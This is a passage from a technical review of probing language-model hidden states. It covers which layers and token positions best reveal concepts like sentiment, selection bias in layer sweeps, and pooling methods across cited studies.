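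Three features of the experiment make the result harder to interpret. All the test cases came from places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, so the continuations were probably easier than average to predict. The run with the transplanted state also received that next token, so the model could sometimes have guessed "York" from "New" without much help from the state. And a state transplanted at the last layer can't affect later positions, because no later layer attends to it. Some of the decline in accuracy after the middle layers therefore comes from the method, though the specialisation that the architecture should encourage has the same cause.

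### Storage for later or a useful by-product

A state may predict later tokens even if the model computed nothing specifically for them. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations for why a state predicts later tokens. Under "pre-caching", the model computes something at one position that is useless for the next token but will help later. Under "breadcrumbs", it computes only what helps with the next token, and the same information is also useful later.

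To separate pre-caching from breadcrumbs, Wu and colleagues used a method they call myopic training, in which errors at later positions don't affect how the model learns to compute states at earlier ones. Later positions can still attend to those states, so breadcrumbs remain available, but training no longer rewards pre-caching. The increase in loss compared with ordinary training estimates how much pre-caching helps.

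The first experiment uses an artificial task that requires a model to compute values before it needs them. At each step, a two-layer transformer receives a random number x and a signal. The correct output is usually x, but occasionally the signal calls for the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. A good strategy is to compute sin(10x) when x arrives, even though it is irrelevant at that step, and add up the stored values when the sum is needed.

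With ordinary training, the models learned to do this. Linear probes found the sine of the current number after the first layer, and the sines of the earlier numbers only after the second. Even when the sum was needed just 1% of the time, so that about 90% of the stored values would go unused, the ordinary model had a loss of 0.096. The myopic model had a loss of 1.10, not far below the 1.26 from always answering zero.

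Ordinary language gave a different result. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch on passages of 64 tokens:

| Training | Loss on new text |
|---|---|
| ordinary | 3.28 |
| myopic | 3.40 |
| no access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions lowered the loss by 2.05 with ordinary training and by 1.93 with myopic training, so breadcrumbs alone provided about 94% of the benefit. Wu and colleagues also trained a model that took its earlier states from the ordinary model, so that all of its own computation could go toward predicting the next token. Its loss was 3.26, so preparing for later words only slightly reduced the ordinary model's accuracy on the next one.

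In Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between the two kinds of training grew with size. Wu and colleagues conclude that pre-caching becomes more important with scale. But they started these runs from models that had already been trained the ordinary way, so some of the gap may come from changing methods partway through.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add a third explanation, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so if it learns to compute a concept because the concept helps at some positions, it will tend to compute the concept at others too, even where it doesn't help. This could explain why a concept is present at the last token of a text even when neither the next word nor any later word depends on it.

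Rofin and colleagues measured all three influences in a small transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes could recover both squares that affect which moves are legal next and squares that don't. They retrained the model from the same starting point and split every weight update into three parts: direct (from the next move), pre-cached (from later moves, through the state in question) and shared (from everything that bypasses that state). The table gives 95% confidence intervals for how far each part moved the model towards its final representation of a square.

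| Part of the update | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

For squares that don't affect the next move, the direct part was indistinguishable from zero, and sharing appears to have contributed more than pre-caching. Probes also recovered these squares less accurately than the others, and the difference grew with depth, as we would expect if the top layers specialise in predicting the next token.

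Rofin and colleagues found that myopic training on simple children's stories raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, a much larger increase than Wu and colleagues found for GPT-2. The two studies used different models, texts and methods. Wu and colleagues let later errors train the weights that extract information from earlier states. Rofin and colleagues describe blocking that signal too, which would make it harder for a model to use breadcrumbs, so their larger gap may overstate the effect of pre-caching. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations did about equally well after ordinary and myopic training, so the model didn't need pre-caching to represent simple grammar.

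Their largest model was Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, which they studied without retraining. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into many separate features, and removed one feature at a time to compare its effects on the next token and on later ones. Features with an unusually high or low ratio between these effects were more often about code or other formal structure. They also trained linear maps to predict up to five tokens ahead. These maps relied more on features that affected the next token than on features that mainly affected later ones, which favours the breadcrumbs hypothesis.

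So the evidence for pre-caching is stronger in artificial tasks than in everyday language. When a concept such as happiness appears at the last token, the more likely reason is that it helps predict the next word, or that the model computes it at every token. However, none of these tests used a model with more than 3 billion parameters. If pre-caching grows with scale, current models may store considerably more for the rest of the reply.

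### What one vector can lose

However, there is a limit on how well the last token's state can preserve a long input. Barbero and colleagues prove that if a sequence's last token is repeated once, the final states with and without the repeat get arbitrarily close as the sequence gets longer, provided that the influence of position fades with distance. Attention weights sum to one, so the more tokens share them, the less one extra token can change the result.

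Computers store the states with limited precision, so a small enough difference disappears. In Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues compared prompts containing a string of 1s with prompts containing one more 1. At about 50 digits, the difference between the final states was close to the limit of the number format's precision. Varying the digits kept the states apart in longer strings, and adding a comma after every third digit kept them well separated.

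Gemini 1.5 showed a related failure in its answers. When Barbero and colleagues gave it a long string of ones ending in a zero and asked for the last digit, it began to answer "one" once the string was about 300 digits long. It did better when the zero came first. They attribute this to information from early tokens having more routes to the final state. In a two-layer model reading five tokens, information from the first token can reach the last position through any of the five positions, while information from the last token can travel only through the last position itself. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, a 2025 review of this research, notes that the position under the most pressure is also the only one that produces the next token.

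Counting routes gives an upper bound on how much a token can matter, and the proof treats attention weights as fixed. In a real model these weights depend on the text, and the model can learn to attend strongly to one important word. *Stochastic Parroting in Temporal Attention* (2026) criticises an analysis of this type for leaving out that dependence. The collapse also depends on attention being spread widely. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that a form of attention which gives most tokens exactly zero weight reduces the number of competing routes.

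Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts almost surely have different final states at the last token, which seems to contradict the idea of collapse. Random starting weights have zero probability of giving two given prompts the same state, and training doesn't change this. In billions of comparisons across six models, they found no two prompts with the same state.

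The two results are compatible because states can differ and still be very close together. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, and Nikolaou and colleagues note that quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely, can produce collisions. Their algorithm for recovering a prompt uses the states at every position, and they leave recovery from the last state alone as an open problem. To rank texts by how much of a concept they contain, a linear probe needs their states to be not just distinct but far enough apart along a consistent direction.

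*Rep2Text* (2025) tests how much of a text can be recovered from its last-token state. The researchers trained a separate adapter for each length of Wikipedia passage. The adapter passes a single last-token state from layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B to a language model, which tries to reconstruct the passage. The word-overlap score fell from about 0.60 for 8-token passages to about 0.36 for 64-token passages. Scores for meaning and topic fell more slowly. With a smaller Llama model, word overlap dropped to 0.30 at 128 tokens and stayed there at 256, while the topic score remained at 0.68 or higher.

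The model that writes out the text can fill gaps with plausible guesses, so these scores may overstate how much the hidden state retains. Still, no question followed the passages, and the last token kept their topic much better than their wording. The overall happiness of a text is more like a topic than an exact phrase, but a single harmful sentence in a long document may be more like the lone zero among the ones.

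## How well a concept can be read at each layer

If the final layers specialise in predicting the next token, a probe should often do better in the middle of the network than at its end, at least when the next word doesn't depend on the concept. Researchers test this with a layer sweep, in which they train a separate probe at every layer and compare the scores.

### Image classifiers and BERT

The first layer sweeps used image classifiers and showed the opposite pattern. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained linear probes to predict the same labels that the network was trained to predict. For ResNet-50, a network that identifies objects in photographs, the probe's error rate fell at almost every step, from 99% on the raw pixels to 77% about halfway through and 31% after the last block.

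Alain and Bengio explain why this result is compatible with the data processing inequality. That theorem implies that no layer can contain more information about the image than the layer before it, because each layer receives only the previous layer's output. They point out that a linear probe measures how accessible information is, not how much of it there is.

Negation is a simple example. Let a be 1 if a text contains "happy" and −1 if it contains "sad", and let b be −1 if the text negates that word and 1 if it doesn't.

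| Text | a | b | a × b |
|---|---|---|---|
| happy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| not happy | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| sad | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| not sad | −1 | −1 | 1 |

No linear probe can separate the positive texts from the negative ones using a and b, because each group occupies two opposite corners of a square. If a layer multiplies a by b and stores the product as a third number, a linear probe can separate the texts using that number, even though the layer has added no information.

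In a transformer, the inequality applies to a whole row of the grid of hidden states, not to a single position. The state at "is" in the happiness prompt starts out the same for every text and becomes informative only as attention brings in information from other positions. An average over all the tokens is more informative at the start, because the average of the embeddings already reflects which words the text contains. Sweeps of the last token and of averages can therefore have different shapes in the same model.

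A probe can become more accurate over the first layers even if the network has learned nothing about the property. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that layers with random weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2% before the network was trained.

In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) kept BERT's weights fixed and trained classifiers on eight labelling tasks, from parts of speech to coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Each classifier received a learned weighted sum of a token's states at all layers, and the weights in that sum indicated which layers were most useful for the task. Grammatical information tended to come from shallower layers and information about meaning from deeper ones. But these labels apply to words and phrases, and BERT is an encoder, so we can't infer from this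 order where a decoder model represents the happiness of a whole text.

### Thirty-two tasks and a gain in the middle

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, ran a much broader sweep, using 32 English tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, which tests how useful a model's vectors are for other tasks. Ten are classification tasks, such as identifying emotions, toxic comments and the sentiment of tweets. The others involve grouping texts by topic, ranking search results and judging whether two texts have similar meanings. The models included the decoders Pythia and Llama 3, the encoder BERT, and Mamba, which processes text in order without attention.

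On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one. The average improvement was between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. The paper doesn't state how the tokens' states were combined for these tasks, so it's unclear which token positions the result applies to.

Requiring only that some intermediate layer beat the final layer is also a lenient test. A 24-layer model has 23 earlier layers, and one of them may do better on a single task by chance. The averages over 32 tasks are more convincing because chance differences on individual tasks tend to cancel out.

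To explain the gain, Skean and colleagues computed seven measures of a layer's states:

| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| prompt entropy | how widely the token states within one text spread out |
| dataset entropy | how widely the average states of different texts spread out |
| effective rank | roughly how many directions the states occupy |
| curvature | how sharply the path from one token's state to the next one's turns |
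| InfoNCE, LiDAR and DiME | whether two misspelled copies of a text have similar states, compared with other texts |

Prompt entropy is central to their explanation. Put the token states of one text in the rows of a matrix Z, and let λ_1, λ_2, … be the eigenvalues of ZZᵀ, which measure how much of the states' total size lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each by their sum gives shares p_i, and the entropy is

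S = − Σ_i p_i log p_i

If four directions have equal shares, the entropy S is log 4 ≈ 1.39. If one has 97% and the others 1% each, S ≈ 0.17. The effective number of directions is e^S, which is 4 in the first case and about 1.2 in the second. Low entropy means the layer has compressed the text's tokens into a few directions.

Skean and colleagues compared Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters and found that prompt entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers. The drop was deeper in larger models and grew during training. BERT's entropy stayed high across its layers, and Mamba's varied less than Pythia's. Skean and colleagues attribute the drop to next-token training. They suggest that the middle layers discard noise and keep what matters, which would make them the best layers to read from.

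A comparison with vision models supports the link to training. In four image transformers not trained to predict the next patch of an image, classification accuracy kept improving up to the final layers. A fifth, AIM, which is trained to predict the next patch, had both the drop in entropy and the best accuracy in its middle layers.

Compression can't be the only reason middle layers beat the final layer, because this also happens in BERT, which shows little compression. In Pythia-410M, the seven measures correlate strongly with task performance across layers, but two quantities that both change smoothly with depth can easily correlate without one causing the other. The paper's theory also suggests that too much compression within texts makes texts harder to tell apart, so the middle layers would have to strike a balance, and the theory doesn't predict where that balance lies.

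### A sweep inside each layer

Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, asked whether a layer's output is the right vector to probe. A layer computes several vectors before its output, and they recorded eight of these. Their sweep is by far the largest of these studies, with more than 144,000 probe evaluations, about 54,000 of them on language models.

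The language experiments covered nine Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The 24 classification tasks spanned 31 languages and included sentiment, news topics, sarcasm and grammatical correctness. For each location, the researchers averaged the vectors of all tokens except special ones, such as those that mark the start and end of a text, and trained a logistic regression on the averages. We therefore can't infer from these results which layer is best for reading the last prompt token, especially in a chat format where that token is a special marker.

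The best vector to probe usually came from partway through a layer. Attention produces h′(l, t), which the model normalises, or rescales to a standard size, before the feedforward step. This normalised vector was the best one to probe in eight of the nine models. The table shows average accuracy over the 24 tasks. "Best location" means the highest score among all layers and all eight vectors.

| Model | Output of final layer | Output at 60% depth | Normalised vector at 60% depth | Best location |
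|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.5% | 56.1% | 57.6% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.6% | 56.7% | 59.4% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6% | 58.3% | 61.1% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3 1B | 56.6% | 55.5% | 58.6% | 58.6% |
| Llama 3 3B | 58.9% | 59.7% | 61.1% | 61.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9% | 61.3% | 62.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 59.1% | 59.3% | 61.1% | 61.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9% | 61.7% | 63.1% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5% | 62.6% | 64.2% | 64.3% |

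The best location beat the final layer's output by 2.0 to 4.1 points. It was mostly between 50% and 70% of the way through the model, at around 70% in the Qwen3 models and near 50% in the others. Always using the normalised vector at 60% depth gave, on average, 86% of the best location's gain over the final layer.

Only part of this improvement comes from depth. Most probing studies, including that of Zou and colleagues, read the residual stream after a complete layer. With that vector, moving from the final layer to 60% depth changed accuracy by between −1.1 and +1.3 points, or about half a point on average. Even choosing the best layer separately for each model captured only 39% of the available gain, or roughly one point. Researchers who read this vector can therefore expect a much smaller benefit from the middle layers than the headline figure.

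Odonnat and colleagues don't establish why normalising helps. The eight recorded vectors also included h′(l, t) before normalisation, and it was never the best, which suggests that the rescaling itself matters. Perhaps a few tokens have much larger states than the rest and dominate a plain average, whereas normalised states count about equally. If so, normalising might help less for a probe that reads only one token.

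The researchers also tested the 60% rule on the same models and tasks they used to choose it, which helped its results. They chose 60% because it was the average best depth across these nine models, and the normalised vector because it did best on these tasks. A stricter test would choose the depth without one model family and then test it on that family. Without Qwen3, the average best depth would have been closer to 50%, which would have worked less well for Qwen3.

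Their vision experiments help explain the difference between ResNet-50 and language models. If a new set of images differed a lot from a vision model's original training data, accuracy was often highest at an intermediate layer before the model was trained on them. After training on the new labels, accuracy rose steadily towards the final layers. Alain and Bengio probed for the labels that their networks had learned to output, and training pushes the last layer to make those labels easy to read. It also pushes a language model's last layer to make the next word easy to read, but not necessarily the happiness of the text.

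### From processing the context to forming the prediction

In *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) tried to find the depth at which this change of purpose occurs. They gave three decoder models with 7 to 8 billion parameters prompts such as "Let's do some calendar math. Two months from March is". The 144 prompts covered every combination of 12 starting months and 12 intervals.

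They then changed the hidden states in two ways, one layer at a time. To change the input month, they subtracted the average state at the token "March" from the average state at "June" and added the difference at "March". If the model then treats the starting month as June, its answer should shift from May towards August. To change the output month, they subtracted the average last-token state on prompts the model answers with "May" from the average on prompts it answers with "August", and added the difference at the last token.

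Changing the input month worked best in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and changing the last token worked best in the last third. Haim and McNamee conclude that the models first process the context and then form a prediction. A change made at "March" in the last layers has few attention steps left to affect the answer, so the state there may still contain the month even though changing it works less well.

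In another analysis, which applies more directly to reading texts, they ran Wikipedia passages ending in a full stop through the models and compared the final tokens' states in pairs. The deeper the layer, the more closely the distance between two states matched the difference between the models' next-word predictions. Similar texts can have different likely next words, so their final states would tend to move apart in late layers. A happiness probe could still work there, though, if one direction continued to track happiness.

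Replacing only the direction of the last token's state could still change the answer in the final third of the layers, while rescaling its length had no effect at any layer. A projection score such as h · v / ‖v‖ depends on both the direction and the length of the state, so some of the score's variation in late layers may be unrelated to the prediction.

The evidence for two phases comes from one arithmetic task, where the property of interest is also the next word. In such cases, the late layers can reveal the answer very well. Zou and colleagues' results at the token "is" fit this, and their chat model's results on truthfulness show that a decline in the late layers isn't inevitable.

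### Words that fade before the output

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a more striking kind of late decline in Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey prompts the model to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, then checks whether that word shows up in the hidden states.

Lindsey asked the model to "Tell me about" each word and recorded the state at the last prompt token, just before the reply. Subtracting the average state for 100 other words gave a direction specific to that word, which Lindsey then compared with the states at the tokens of the written sentence.

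The word was represented more strongly when the prompt said to think about it than when it said not to. In some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, the representation was "silent", meaning that it was strong in intermediate layers but fell back to the baseline by the final layer. In other models, the word was still detectable in the final layer.

A probe that read only the final layer would miss a silent representation. Next-word training should produce this pattern, because the extra word doesn't help the model write the sentence. Lindsey suggests that more capable models may be more confident about the next token, and that its representation then drowns out everything else.

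Researchers often measure the presence of a word in a state by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. A fall in cosine similarity shows that the word makes up a smaller part of the state, but not that the information is gone. Suppose that a state has a component of size 3 along the word's vector and a component of size 4 at right angles to it. The similarity is 3 / √(3² + 4²) = 0.6. If later layers increase the second component to 40, the similarity falls to 3 / √(3² + 40²) ≈ 0.07, although the word's own component hasn't changed. A trained probe might still be able to read it.

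Silent representations also occur in open models. A replication with 14 of them, from 0.3 to 235 billion parameters, found the effect most clearly in the two largest Qwen3 models. The effect could also vary by word within a model, as in Qwen3-14B, where "mirrors" faded by the final layer but "denim" didn't. The replication gave little support to the idea that confidence causes the fading, because words that faded later weren't consistently the ones for which the model became confident later. When a word remained in the final layer, the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models still had a high probability of copying the sentence correctly rather than writing the word.

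### Whether abstract concepts need deeper layers

If grammar is easiest to read in shallow layers and meaning in deeper ones, the best layer for reading a concept might depend on how abstract the concept is. Work on this idea often uses the term "concept depth", which comes from a 2024 study by Jin and colleagues of how language models acquire knowledge at different layers. On this view, probes should be most accurate in early layers for whether a text mentions a dog and in late layers for whether it is sarcastic.

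As a rough check, the table uses task results from Odonnat and colleagues to show how average accuracy changes when the probe reads the output at 60% depth instead of the final layer's output.

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Average change | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| sentiment | 8 | +3.8 points | +2.0 to +8.9 |
| topic | 10 | −1.2 points | −4.7 to +0.6 |
| grammatical correctness | 2 | +0.7 points | +0.3 to +1.0 |
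| sarcasm | 1 | −3.4 points | |

All eight sentiment tasks improved at 60% depth, while the topic tasks stayed about the same or got worse. An average over all tasks hides this difference, and the sentiment results are more relevant to measuring happiness.

How useful a concept is for predicting words may explain the pattern better than how abstract it is, at least for topic. An article about football will probably continue with words about football, so information about its topic is still useful in the final layers. Its sentiment often has less influence on the next word. Abstractness doesn't explain the pattern well, because sentiment seems more abstract than topic, yet sentiment, not topic, was easier to read at the earlier of the two depths. Sarcasm is arguably more abstract still, and it was easier to read at the final layer. But two depths are too few to locate the peak for any task,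 and the tasks also differ in language, difficulty and number of classes.

The best relative depth in one model family may also be a poor choice in another, even for the same concept and dataset. On DBpedia, which involves sorting descriptions of things into categories, moving to 60% depth raised accuracy by 1.5 to 2 points in all three Llama 3 models but lowered it by 5 to 9 points in the three Qwen3 models.

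There may also be no single best layer. *The Concept Allocation Zone* measured how well hidden states at each layer separate two classes of text. It covered 35 models and seven concepts, including sentiment, negation, certainty and moral value. The separation often had several peaks, which the preprint interprets as several zones where the model organises a concept. If two peaks have similar heights, small changes in the data could move the "best" layer from one to the other. The preprint has a single author, and its second version retracts some claims from the first, so its details need independent confirmation. Even so, the multiple peaks are a good reason to plot separation at every layer before choosing one.

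The best layer for reading a concept is not necessarily the best layer for steering it, so a sweep of probes across layers shows only where to read it.

### The best of 160 cells

Because the best score among many locations is partly luck, a sweep can make the choice of layer look more important than it is.

Suppose that a researcher tries 32 layers and 5 token positions, which makes 160 cells of the grid. A probe at any of these cells has a true accuracy of 80%, and the test set has 500 texts. The standard error of each measured accuracy is

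√( 0.8 × 0.2 / 500 ) ≈ 0.018

or 1.8 percentage points. Most cells will score between 76% and 84%. But the highest of 160 independent draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.7 standard errors above the average, so the best cell should score about

80% + 2.7 × 1.8% ≈ 85%

The researcher would report a gain of nearly 5 points from choosing the right layer and position, even though the choice made no difference.

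Real cells aren't independent. Neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream, and every probe faces the same 500 texts, so a text that misleads one probe will often mislead the others. If every pair of cells has the same correlation ρ between their errors, the expected excess shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ):

| Correlation between cells | Expected score of the best cell |
|---|---|
| 0 | 84.8% |
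| 0.5 | 83.4% |
| 0.75 | 82.4% |
| 0.9 | 81.5% |

Even at a correlation of 0.9, the best cell appears 1.5 points better than it is, which is more than the average gain Odonnat and colleagues found from choosing the best layer of the ordinary residual stream.

They call their best-location results "oracle" gains to acknowledge that finding them requires the test scores. But luck is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the same vector won in eight of nine models, at similar depths. If all locations were equally good, the winners would be scattered over many layers and all eight vectors. The general location is more certain than the exact size of each model's gain.

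The remedy is to use different texts for choosing the cell and for reporting its score. The researcher trains the probes on one set, picks the best cell on a second (the validation set), and tests only that cell on a third to get the reported score. In the example, the winner might score 85% on the validation set, but its expected score on the third set is 80%, because the luck that raised its validation score doesn't carry over to new texts. If there are too few texts for three sets, cross-validation can serve the same purpose, provided that each round chooses the cell again without using its test texts.

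The validation set has to be large enough to distinguish cells with similar accuracy. If one cell has a true accuracy of 82% and another 80%, a validation set of 500 texts will often put them in the wrong order. The final score will still be unbiased, but it may belong to the weaker cell. On TruthfulQA, Zou and colleagues found a 10-point gap between the layer they chose with six questions and the layer that did best on the test. The gap probably reflects both a poor choice and the best layer's luck on the test.

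To test whether a concept is readable at all, a researcher can also shuffle the training labels and repeat the entire sweep many times. For two equally common classes and 500 test texts, the best of 160 independent cells would reach about 56% accuracy with shuffled labels. A peak of 56% at a middle layer would therefore be no evidence that the concept is readable, although the same score at a single cell chosen in advance would be well above chance.

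## The last token compared with other positions and averages

In the studies described in the previous section, Odonnat and colleagues averaged over the tokens of a text, while Zou and colleagues read a single token. Studies that try both on the same texts have found that neither is consistently better. When a text stands alone, an average often gives a better reading than the last token, sometimes by a wide margin. Asking about the concept after the text can remove that advantage, but in some experiments it also made the last token less accurate.

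### Turning many states into one vector

A text of T tokens has T hidden states at a given layer, h_1 to h_T. A probe that takes one vector as input needs a rule for pooling them:

| Method | Pooled vector |
|---|---|
| last token | h_T |
| mean | (h_1 + h_2 + … + h_T) / T |
| max | in each dimension, the largest value among the T states |
| min | in each dimension, the smallest value among the T states |
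| concatenated | the mean, max and min vectors placed end to end |
| attention | Σ_t α_t h_t, where α_t = exp(s_t) / Σ_k exp(s_k) |

Attention pooling gives each token t a score s_t for how much it should count, and a softmax turns these scores into weights α_t that sum to one. The researcher usually trains a vector q together with the probe and sets s_t = q · h_t.

In a hypothetical example, a model reads the film review "Great start awful ending" with one token per word, and its state at each token has two numbers. The first number reflects praise, the second reflects criticism, and the probe subtracts the second from the first.

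| Token | State | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Great | (6, 0) | 6 |
| start | (1, 1) | 0 |
| awful | (0, 3) | −3 |
| ending | (1, 2) | −1 |

The pooling rules disagree about whether the review is positive:

| Method | Pooled vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| last token | (1, 2) | −1 |
| mean | (2, 1.5) | 0.5 |
| max | (6, 3) | 3 |
| min | (0, 0) | 0 |
| concatenated, same weights for each part | (2, 1.5, 6, 3, 0, 0) | 3.5 |
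| attention with q = (0, 1) | (0.52, 2.49) | −2.0 |
| attention with q = (1, 0) | (5.92, 0.03) | 5.9 |

In a real experiment, each method would have its own trained weights, which would shift these scores. But training can't recover information that pooling has dropped. If the state at "ending" contains little information about the word "great", no last-token probe can detect it.

For a linear probe, the score of the average state equals the average of the tokens' scores, here (6 + 0 − 3 − 1) / 4 = 0.5. A mean probe therefore weights every token equally, including early tokens that couldn't attend to the text after them.

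### Six pooling methods for sentiment and emotion

Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, tested all six methods on Llama chat models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They trained twelve kinds of classifier on the residual stream at each layer, from logistic regression to small neural networks. Three of their datasets, SST-2, IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes, contain film reviews labelled positive or negative. The fourth, Emotion, contains short texts labelled as joy, sadness, anger, fear, love or surprise.

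The table compares the best last-token result with the best result from any other method.

| Dataset | 1B: last token | 1B: best other | 3B: last token | 3B: best other | 8B: last token | 8B: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.5% | 94.5% | 95.2% | 95.9% | 95.3% | 96.1% |
| IMDB | 90.1% | 94.0% | 91.8% | 95.2% | 92.7% | 95.8% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 87.9% | 89.4% | 89.5% | 90.9% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
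| Emotion | 68.3% | 78.8% | 69.4% | 82.2% | 68.9% | 86.9% |

The last token scored lower in all twelve comparisons. On Emotion, its score also did not improve with a larger model, while the best pooled result rose by 8 points.

The probes appear to have read the texts alone, since Di Palma and colleagues describe questions only for a separate test in which they asked the models to classify the texts. If so, at the last token the model was predicting how a review might continue, which gives little reason to expect sentiment to be especially easy to read there. Even so, probing the 8B model's last token gave better results on Emotion than asking the model, which reached 44.6% with a plain question and 56.1% with step-by-step reasoning. The probe had the advantage of 6,000 labelled texts.

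The small gaps may be due to chance. Di Palma and colleagues list only training and test sets and rank their results by test accuracy, so the selection bias described in the previous section applies to both columns. The bias favours "best other" because that column reports the best of five methods rather than the result of one. On Rotten Tomatoes, the 8B model's gap of 0.2 points is two reviews out of 1,066. On SST-2, the gap is 13 reviews out of 1,821. But chance can't explain the larger gaps. The standard error is about 0.3 points on IMDB, where the gap is 3.1 points, and about 1 point on Emotion, where the gap is 18 points.

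The concatenated vector often scored highest. It is three times as long as the others, so a probe on it has three times as many weights, but this explains little of the gap because shorter vectors scored almost as well. On IMDB, the plain mean reached 95.76% in the 8B model and the concatenated vector reached 95.79%. On Emotion, max pooling reached 86.6% and the concatenated vector reached 86.9%. That max-pooling result used LightGBM, a classifier built from decision trees, so a linear probe might not have matched it.

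Di Palma and colleagues use a method they call attention pooling, which involves no training. They set s_t to the average of the numbers in h_t. If these averages are similar for all tokens, the weights are almost equal and the result is close to a plain mean. This is consistent with the results for the 1B model, where attention pooling and the plain mean tied on SST-2 and differed by 0.04 points on IMDB.

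The last token also gave its best results at later layers than pooling did. In the 3B model, it did best at the 14th layer on all three sets of reviews, whereas the best pooled results came from the fourth to the sixth layer, though some later layers were almost as good. This is expected, since an average includes every word even at the first layer. On Emotion, the 8B model's best pooled result came from the output of the first layer, which suggests that single emotion words may account for much of that result.

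### Learning where to read

A researcher can also let the probe learn which tokens matter. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested attention probes with this form:

s_t = q · h_t + p · t

ŷ = Σ_t α_t ( v · h_t )

Here v serves as the probe's usual weights, and p is a learned preference for early or late positions. A probe with several heads learns a separate q, p and v for each head and sums the results. When q and p are zero, the probe weights all tokens equally, which makes it a mean probe. As p grows, the weight shifts to the last token until the probe becomes a last-token probe.

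EleutherAI compared mean, last-token and attention probes on two collections of datasets, using two Gemma models with about 2 billion parameters. Mean probes generally beat last-token probes in the first collection, which includes product reviews, news topics and attempts to get around a model's safety training. Last-token probes generally won in the second, which comes from an earlier study called *Neurons in a Haystack*. An eight-head attention probe mostly beat the mean probe in the first collection but was not clearly better than the last-token probe in the second. The attention probe includes the last-token probe as a special case, but training won't necessarily find that solution even when it is the best one.

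Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, extended the idea to layers. Their probes combine the tokens within each layer, then combine the resulting vectors across layers. Using Llama-3.2-3B, they compared fixed pooling, a "scoring gate" and multi-head self-attention for both steps. Self-attention also lets the probe relate tokens to one another.

The existing method MULI provides a comparison with the last prompt token. It classifies a prompt using the model's scores for the first token of the reply. The model computes these scores from the last prompt token's final-layer state. The table gives accuracy for the three datasets that Di Palma and colleagues also used. For ToxicChat and WildGuardMix, two collections of safe and unsafe prompts, it gives F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms.

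| Method | Trained parameters | IMDB | SST-2 | Emotion | ToxicChat | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first-token scores (MULI) | 0.1–0.8 million | 86.5 | 93.2 | 64.1 | 77.8 | 83.8 |
| fixed pooling | up to 0.02 million | 94.1 | 92.3 | 69.2 | 73.5 | 82.8 |
| scoring gate | 0.1 million | 95.1 | 94.4 | 84.6 | 80.5 | 86.0 |
| multi-head self-attention | 35 million | 95.2 | 95.4 | 87.7 | 84.5 | 88.6 |

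Fixed pooling over all tokens and layers did worse than the first-token scores on three of the five datasets, so using more tokens and layers doesn't help by itself. The scoring gate beat both methods on every dataset. The ToxicChat figure for MULI comes from earlier work and may involve a different language model. Meyoyan and Del Corro tuned their probes on validation sets, so their results are less likely to reflect lucky selection than those of Di Palma and colleagues.

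On Emotion, the gate beat fixed pooling by 15 points. Much of that difference could come from how the two methods use layers rather than tokens. Di Palma and colleagues reached 82.2% by applying fixed pooling to one early layer of the same language model, so averaging over all layers may have diluted the signal from a good one.

The gate can't pick out a single token from a long text. Its scores are s_t = tanh(w · h_t), which always lie between −1 and 1, so no token can weigh more than e² ≈ 7.4 times as much as another. In a 100-token text, the largest possible weight for one token is

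e / (e + 99/e) ≈ 0.07

or 7%. It works more like an adjustable average than a selection.

Self-attention has no such limit, and it had the best results throughout. When Meyoyan and Del Corro trained the probes on WildGuardMix and tested them on ToxicChat, F1 was 53.3 for fixed pooling, 64.8 for the gate and 72.9 for self-attention. They attribute the gains mainly to where the probe reads. But the self-attention probe has 35 million parameters and relates tokens to one another, so it does some computation of its own. Its accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that the language model had already computed the property. The experiments also didn't include a probe on the last token's hidden states in the middle layers, which would be the fairest comparison.

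### When the prompt asks about the concept

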